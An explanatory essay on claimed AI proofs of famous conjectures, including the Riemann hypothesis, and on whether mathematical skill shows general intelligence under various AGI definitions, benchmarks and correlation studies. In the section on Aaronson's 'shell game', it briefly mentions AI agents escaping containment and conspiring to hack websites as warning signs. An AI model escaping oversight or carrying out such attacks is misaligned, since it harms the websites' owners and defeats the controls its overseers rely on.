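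Mathematicians already knew that no zero has a real part of 1 or more, and that there are none in a region just below 1. That region gets thinner as the imaginary part of s grows, but OpenAI's model proved that a strip of fixed width has no zeros. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal. The result did not come from the standard single prompt, and people edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

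Another result proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Suppose we have a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns modulo a large number p, and we know that some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. The conjecture says that finding a choice that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method.

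Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks working through the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture herself since about 2009. She says the main innovation is a new code, a systematic way of writing information with redundancy, which avoids the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts.

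### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a larger family of functions. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao had said in October that the problem was beyond current AI. In August, Anthropic had said it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

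Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. This is stronger verification than most of the October results have had. It also avoids the translation problem with Navier–Stokes, because there is no written proof that could have been mistranslated into code.

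The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide, because it requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into two main parts. The hard part shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below roughly the square root of x throughout some very long intervals, which occur arbitrarily far out. The other part shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would violate this bound. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero to the left of ½ with one to the right, so every nontrivial zero must have real part exactly ½.

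*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note by Alpöge that gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the problem. That argument relies on zeros of high multiplicity, and it is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a more general situation where they might work again. They imitated multiplicity by chaining together theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the number up to which the primes are counted, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

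This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. If it is accurate, Claude made a major conceptual contribution, but an expert chose the direction over about six weeks. The October results needed much less guidance, but none was as famous as this one. The Riemann hypothesis is also harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. As thezvi points out, earlier successes may have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

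### Do the proofs give anyone understanding?

A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the AI results aren't proofs. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, makes a related complaint about the October release. It says that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems only as a proxy for new understanding, and accuses OpenAI of taking the credit without providing that understanding.

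These are good reasons to doubt how much the results have helped mathematics so far, but weaker reasons to doubt that the systems can reason. A model that finds a valid proof of a theorem no one had been able to prove has solved the problem, even if it explains the proof badly.

Some of the proofs are also becoming easier to understand. Within weeks, people had compressed the Riemann code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand the argument. Experts were quicker to understand the proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which implies that quantum computers have no large advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no questions. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an internal Claude model. By the time it announced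 the result in November 2026, experts had read and understood the proof, and four of them had written an exposition for other researchers.

### Are the systems creating new mathematics?

The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid objects that new mathematics is not being created. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both give this objection some support. The Navier–Stokes proof completed a programme that two people had designed. Tao had said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. But Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, reports that as far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

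But mathematicians build on earlier work too, and few of them invent a new kind of mathematics. If the Riemann hypothesis didn't require one, then solving it was a poor test of whether a system can create one. The claim that AI can't solve the hardest research problems has proved false, but its ability to develop a new theory is still largely untested. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof is the best evidence against a strict reading of Abouzaid's objection. The new code is a mathematical object that people had looked for and not found, though it is still far from a new theory.

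Aaronson is much more impressed than the critics. His post on the Riemann result is titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models, implying that they only repeat patterns from their training data. But Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas from the proof will take years, and he thinks people would very likely have proved his own conjecture given a few more years. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers has said AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year.

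The strongest remaining part of the objection concerns the choice of questions. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a great contribution that had shaken the world, but he says in HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* that AI is far better at solving problems than at posing them, that the questions it asks are not very important, and that asking good ones takes more creativity. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff decided which 4,000 problems to try. These results are therefore little evidence of whether a system could find a question worth asking.

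## Would such a system meet any definition of artificial general intelligence?

Suppose a system has scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO and we know nothing else about it. It could be a general assistant like Opus 5, or it could be unable to do anything except solve Olympiad problems. For each definition of AGI, we can ask whether the score alone would qualify the system, and whether a system could qualify without such a score.

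The people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" meant it to imply breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001, Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as a book title. The book added the requirement that the system learn to solve kinds of problem that were unfamiliar to it when it was built.

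### Definitions by work and by breadth

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An Olympiad score is poor evidence of autonomy, because other people choose the problems and state them exactly. It is even worse evidence that a system can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, working hours or wages, or whether manual labour counts, but contest problems are a negligible part of paid work on any reading. Even a system that could replace every research mathematician would fall far short of the definition, because so few people do that job.

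OpenAI has since become less specific about AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and the interviewer would probably disagree about the year it arrived. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) still says the company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but it doesn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as less about AGI and more about power.

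The best-known attempt at a precise scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels:

- Level 0, No AI
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
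- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone

The system's performance is well past the 99th percentile of skilled adults, since only about 1% of the 2026 contestants had full marks and the contestants are already among the best students in their countries. It isn't quite Superhuman, because a few contestants matched it and the maximum score is 42.

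Success in competition mathematics alone would place a system in the narrow category. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and an Olympiad specialist would belong in the same category. The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) requires a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

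Under the same scheme, the chatbots of 2024 count as "Emerging AGI" because they could do many things about as well as an unskilled person. A chatbot that couldn't solve a single Olympiad problem therefore ranks as more general than a system with full marks and no other known ability. The scale should work this way if AGI is about breadth, but it also means that the term "AGI" covers some fairly weak systems.

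*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the scale more strictly, reserving the term AGI for the Competent level, meaning a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. On this definition, a system can't make up for missing abilities by being above the median in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues use only two categories of generality, which is crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised them for this and proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This scale could distinguish a program that only solves Olympiad problems from one that also does physics and programming, but an Olympiad score alone would still only support a place near the bottom.

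One principle behind the levels does help our system. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A model's rating therefore stays the same even if it finds its proofs by trying an enormous number of possibilities, as some people suspect of the Riemann proof.

### Ten faculties instead of one level

Burnell and colleagues, including several of the people who proposed the levels, now propose measuring ten faculties separately. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report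 what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

Full marks at the IMO are evidence about reasoning and problem solving, but they are not enough to score either faculty, because Burnell and colleagues call for several tasks in different formats for each one. The format of a single test can inflate the score of a person or a machine.

They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is a hypothesis, and the paper's example profiles describe invented systems. Good tests barely exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, the faculties we most need information about in a system that wins mathematics Olympiads. As a result, nobody could have completed a profile for a real system in March 2026.

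### The Hendrycks score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and publishes scores against that standard. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the MATH dataset, and his co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The scores cover ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

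| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Perfect mathematical ability therefore adds at most 10 points. Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each, one for rudimentary skill and one for proficiency. Proficiency in algebra and geometry means solving problems from American school contests. For arithmetic, a score above 95% on GSM8K is enough, as long as the system hasn't memorised the answers. An IMO paper has no calculus questions, so full marks don't prove that our system deserves all 10 points, though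 it would be surprising if it didn't.

Full points for mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing would give the system 30 out of 100, which is too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that advanced mathematics also needs on-the-spot reasoning, and a system that writes proofs in English can evidently read and write, but the reasoning tests go well beyond proofs. In one question, the system has to say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that they have gone mouldy. In another test, it has to sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

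The mathematics tests are also too easy to measure recent progress. GPT-5 already scored all 10 points in October 2025, so the full marks of 2026, the Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't have raised its score.

Someone who thinks mathematics is especially important could object to the equal weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. Suppose mathematics were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70. GPT-5 earned 47 of the 90 points available outside mathematics, so it would score 30 + (47/90) × 70, or about 67 instead of 57. An Olympiad specialist would score 30. Mathematics can't be enough by itself unless the other abilities are given no weight.

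Adding up the points lets strong abilities hide a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten abilities as well as the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taken literally, this comparison means scoring a system by its lowest ability, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

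OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject definitions based on money because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions too. Profit is the only standard here that a purely mathematical system could meet in principle, if enough customers paid for theorems. This is a good reason not to use it as a measure of generality.

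### Learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had already objected to this sort of scoring in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). He advises against using a list of human mental abilities as a strict template for AI. He would leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, and instead test how well a system learns new skills.

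Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, his measure divides how far a system has to generalise to new situations by the knowledge its developers built in plus the experience it needed. A high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence under this definition, because developers can produce skill at the task with enough data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

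A student who prepares for the Olympiad by studying 20 problems a day for ten years sees 73,000 problems. AlphaProof's developers gave it 80 million statements to practise on, about 1,100 times as many. If AlphaProof and the student earned the same score, Chollet would consider the student more intelligent. We know our hypothetical system's score but not how much training it took, so we can't judge its intelligence by his definition. More generally, he concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

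Even with full training records, the comparison would be hard because a student also has innate abilities and years of experience outside mathematics, and nobody knows how to convert these into a number of practice problems.

It's also debatable whether efficiency is what we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it's all people ordinarily mean by the word. Suppose two systems could do every job a person can, but one had needed a thousand times more training. Most people would call both generally intelligent, and both would meet OpenAI's definition, but Chollet would rate the one that needed more training far lower. The disagreement is over whether "intelligence" describes what the finished system can do or how efficiently it learned, and Morris and colleagues deliberately chose the former.

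Some of what Chollet wrote about deep learning in 2019 now looks too pessimistic. He compared its models to a lookup table that handles a new case by finding the most similar old one, though he meant this conceptually and allowed that later methods might generalise better. The October results include proofs of hundreds of open problems, which a table of old answers could not supply, so the models must generalise quite far within mathematics. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, uses puzzles that require little prior knowledge to test whether systems can also handle unfamiliar kinds of task.

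### The rules of two forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two widely cited questions about AGI. Their rules matter because many people quote the forecasts without reading them. The first asks when a "weakly general AI" will exist. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

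- Pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and the machine has to convince them that it is the human. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short language puzzles that need knowledge of the world. For example, a reader has to work out what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large.
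- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the picture on the screen and the normal controls, after less than 100 hours of play.

Full marks at the IMO would help with only one of the four conditions, the SAT score, and wouldn't be enough to show that a system meets it. The 75th percentile corresponded to 600 points out of 800 in 2016, which is easy for an Olympiad champion, but the system must also read the exam from images. AlphaProof couldn't have done that because it worked only with formal statements. The training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. Such a model could fail the condition on this technicality, however good it is at mathematics.

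A single system has to meet all four conditions. According to Matuschak's copy of the rules, developers may not simply combine specialised programs, and the system should be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said that only the Atari condition remained. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Unless one of these models can do all three, his list doesn't show that any single system has met three of the four conditions.

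People also disagree about which condition is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because only that condition involves opponents trying to make the system fail. For instance, a judge could ask for something that a commercial chatbot's developer has trained it to refuse. If the paper is right, the outcome may depend more on the judges' tricks than on how well the system reasons.

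The second question is about the "first general AI system" and is considerably harder. Its rules mention answering questions and assembling a physical model, during which the system should be able to report its progress and identify objects. A system that can't control a robot fails, however good it is at mathematics. Manifold, a prediction-market site with a copy of the rules, lists three ways to settle the question: a direct demonstration on all the criteria, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

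| Definition | What a system needs | Is mathematics alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better results than people in most economically valuable work | No, contest problems are a negligible share of work |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | At least the median skilled adult's performance on most non-physical tasks | No, full marks show only a narrow ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points over ten equally weighted abilities | No, it gives at most 10 points |
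| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills across many tasks | No, the score doesn't reveal how efficiently the system learned |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes four tests | No, it helps with one test |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that meets every criterion, including physical assembly | No |

None of these definitions requires Olympiad skill either. Most well-educated adults couldn't solve an IMO problem, so a system that matched a typical adult at everything could reach the Competent level without scoring a point at the IMO. Because full marks aren't enough to meet these definitions, their value as evidence of AGI depends on whether systems that earn them also tend to have the other abilities required.

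### The chess precedent

Critics who say that full marks prove little may seem to have changed the rules after losing. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and the complaint that critics keep moving it is much older than language models. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking.

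In the early 1970s, many people thought that chess drew on the whole of rational thought. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1973 that a human player needs planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, among other abilities. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves.

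According to Chollet, the mistake is to assume that anything that plays chess must have the general abilities a person uses to learn it. Developers can build a chess program without those abilities by taking shortcuts that no human player could. We can safely infer intelligence from chess skill in people, because nobody is born knowing the game and a good player must have learned it with a mind that can learn other things.

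SignalFire's *A gold at the Math Olympiad isn't everything* (2025), a blog post from an investment firm, makes a similar point about the IMO. It notes that human champions are specialists too, and that we wouldn't expect a top mathematician to be an expert novelist or politician. That is true, but we still expect a gold medallist to remember yesterday's conversation and to be able to learn a simple video game. Metaculus and Hendrycks and colleagues test for these abilities, which we take for granted in a person but not in a program.

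People who dropped chess as a test of general intelligence after 1997 did change the standard, and they were right to. Hofstadter's guess was reasonable in 1979, but it was wrong. It implied that Deep Blue would have other abilities, and Deep Blue clearly didn't. Keeping the old standard would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent.

### Aaronson's "shell game"

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, thinks this sort of reply has become an excuse. He wrote the post on 15 September, a week after the Navier–Stokes proof was announced. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can now solve Millennium Problems, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will change their minds when it does something else. He says that they did deny it, and that they won't change their minds next time either.

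His test is to imagine sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years and to ask whether it looks like the beginning of a Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI. He says he would have said yes then, so he has to say yes now. As he remembers it, even his most sceptical colleagues in 2006 would have accepted two warning signs: AI agents that escape their containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI systems that solve major mathematical problems.

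The test protects against hindsight because it holds people to the standard they had before they knew the result. But that standard can be wrong, as it was for chess. If Hofstadter had heard about Deep Blue in 1979, he would have had to agree that general intelligence had arrived.

Aaronson's case is stronger than the one for chess because he cites both hacking websites and proving theorems. These activities are quite different, so a shortcut that explains success at one may not explain success at the other. His claim is also about a Singularity, which could begin before any system meets the definitions above, and he mentions that he still does chores such as unloading his dishwasher.

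Deep Blue had no abilities outside chess, which was enough to show that it lacked general intelligence. Opus 5, the model that scored 42 points, also does programming and office work. A critic who cites Deep Blue today therefore has to show that these systems lack a specific ability.

### Honest revisions and evasions

These definitions of AGI may have faults, but none was invented to explain away a perfect IMO score, since all of them came before it. OpenAI wrote its definition in 2018, Chollet in 2019, and Morris and colleagues in 2023, all before any AI system reached medal standard at the IMO. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs after the gold medals of 2025 but before the full marks of 2026.

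Some people are also doubting the next test in advance. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, could satisfy the rules for the "first general AI system". The market put the chance that the rules are too weak at 76%, though on very little trading. If a system passes and the market's creator then denies that it is AGI, it will be unfair to accuse him of inventing the objection afterwards. However, he will decide the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which leaves him plenty of room to change his standard later.

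Critics can have honest reasons to revise a test after a machine passes it, because some flaws only become visible then. For example, nobody could inspect Deep Blue in 1979. A late revision can be honest if it identifies what the test was supposed to measure and gives evidence that the system lacks it. It should also admit that the earlier expectation was wrong and say what result would change the critic's mind next time. Others can check a claim such as "The IMO was meant to show general learning, and this model can't learn a simple new game", but they can't check "That isn't real reasoning" unless the critic explains what real reasoning would allow the system to do.

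80,000 Hours describes a prediction that was specific enough to be proved wrong. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no language model would ever learn this from text, not even a "GPT-5000". Within months, GPT-3.5 could get this right some of the time, and GPT-4 could do so easily. LeCun could honestly have kept his wider doubts about language models, but he would have needed a different argument for them, and claiming that the example had never mattered would have been evasive.

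Enthusiasts can also make their claims impossible to disprove, as a company does when it announces that AGI is close and then stops defining it. If Altman is right that people won't agree on the year AGI arrives, forecasts of that year from his company and others mean little unless they come with a definition.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that there is no clear threshold for AGI because different capabilities will arrive at different times. It recommends that governments instead watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or having expert knowledge of viruses. It notes that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

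This is sensible advice for governments, which need to know what a system can do and don't need the label. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the system can reason about anything a person can. Seven months later, Hendrycks and his new co-authors did set a threshold for AGI, which excluded all physical skills, including folding clothes.

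## Does skill at mathematics go with skill at other kinds of reasoning?

Students who are good at mathematics usually do fairly well in other subjects. If the same held for AI systems, a mathematics score would be a convenient proxy for general reasoning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, note that mathematics is already a popular proxy. Some researchers also hope that learning mathematics will improve a model's general reasoning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, cite evidence that it does so for people and ask whether it does for language models.

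Skill at mathematics may simply accompany other skills, perhaps because the companies with the most computing power build the models that are best at everything. Or training in mathematics may improve other skills, an effect researchers call transfer. Comparing the scores of many models can show whether the skills go together, but to test for transfer, researchers have to train a model on mathematics alone and measure whether its other skills improve.

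### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or g, contributes to all the scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

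Statisticians estimate g by finding the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for the following share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests are unrelated (r = 0), the largest factor explains 10% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.475, it explains about 53%. Correlations between real tests aren't all equal, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a similar range of 40% to 60% for people. Krakauer adds that independently built sets of tests produce almost the same general factor, and that this factor predicts job performance, education and health.

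Psychologists disagree about why the factor exists. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as how fast it processes information. Others think that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On either view, a mathematics score predicts a person's other abilities only moderately well. If two tests correlate at 0.5, one accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

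### The same pattern across language models

Ilić and Gignac analysed language models' test scores as if the models were people. In March 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, then removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading, and included the GSM8K word problems. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, more than it does in people.

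Ilić and Gignac did not conclude that the models were generally intelligent. They left open whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or achievement, as when a student passes an exam by studying the material rather than by being clever. Gignac and another colleague had also proposed that the "general" in AGI should refer to the pattern of correlations and not to human-level performance. By that definition, a group of quite weak models could show general intelligence, so a finding of "AGI" would not show whether they match people.

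Later analyses also point to one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for those of different kinds. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on a similar one.

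### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player has a rating and a chess puzzle can have one too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

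expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, which is 4.6 points below a model with a capability of 150. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the model should score 1/(1 + e^(−0.97)), or about 72%. WeirdML has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score about 59%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

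The formula has no separate term for mathematics. It assumes that one number determines how well a model should do on everything, so a high index doesn't show that a model's abilities are equally strong. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that a single number would miss. It found one further component, of borderline statistical significance, and described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" In agentic tasks, a model takes many steps on its own, often using other software.

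Epoch AI calculated this component to be independent of overall capability, so it describes how models of the same general level differ. It suggests that those better at agentic work tend to be worse at mathematics, but the effect is small and may be noise. If the effect is real, a model unusually good at mathematics for its general level may be slightly worse than expected at acting on its own, which is an important part of several definitions of AGI.

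### Why the correlations may mislead

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose one old model scores 10% on a mathematics test and 20% on a coding test, while another scores 20% and 10%. One new model scores 80% on mathematics and 90% on coding, while another scores 90% and 80%. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, yet the correlation between mathematics and coding scores across all four models is 0.96. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data. Models released years apart differ on almost every task, which helps explain the high correlations for some benchmarks, including FrontierMath.

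Even among models of the same age, scores in different subjects may have common causes. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, though the benefit diminished with size. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers optimise them for known benchmarks. If a company trains its model on mathematics, coding and science, its scores in all three will rise together even if training in one subject does nothing for the others.

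If developers put much more effort into mathematics than into other subjects, this kind of correlation should weaken. Krakauer found such a drop across four benchmarks, two in mathematics, one in coding and one in general knowledge. For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation. For models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the figures were 0.43 and 64%.

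This is weak evidence because the later group contains only four models. Saturation could also have contributed to the drop. Once every model scores above 90% on GSM8K, the remaining differences are small and may be mostly noise, which would weaken the correlation.

### How much is a medal worth as evidence?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a mathematical result should change our minds. In its odds form, it is:

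odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose we start by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that a system is a general reasoner, and then learn that the system has won an Olympiad gold medal.

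Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being a general reasoner before we learn that it won gold. If 90% of general reasoners would win gold and only 18% of other systems would, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the probability rises to 5/14, or about 36%. If developers train so heavily for the contest that 60% of systems without general reasoning would also win gold, the ratio is only 1.5, the odds become 1.5:9, and the probability rises to about 14%. The medal is weaker evidence in the second case because more systems without general reasoning could win it, although a general reasoner is just as likely to win in both cases.

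We should also be careful about counting several medals as independent evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 5 would raise the probability from 10% to about 74%. But a system that wins one contest because of specialised training will probably win the next for the same reason, so the second medal adds little. Success in a field that the developers had not trained the system for would add more.

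Nobody knows the true ratio. It depends partly on how far training can improve a model's mathematics without improving its other reasoning. Researchers can measure this in small models.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to test more than 20 open models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) that had been trained in reasoning. Four benchmarks covered mathematics, and four covered other kinds of reasoning, such as coding, graduate-level science, medicine and planning. The other four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following instructions.

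They compared each model with the base model that its developers had started from. The relative gain on a benchmark is the new score minus the old one, divided by the old one. Averaging these gains within each group gives the Transferability Index:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its scores on other reasoning rise by 10%, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at other reasoning.

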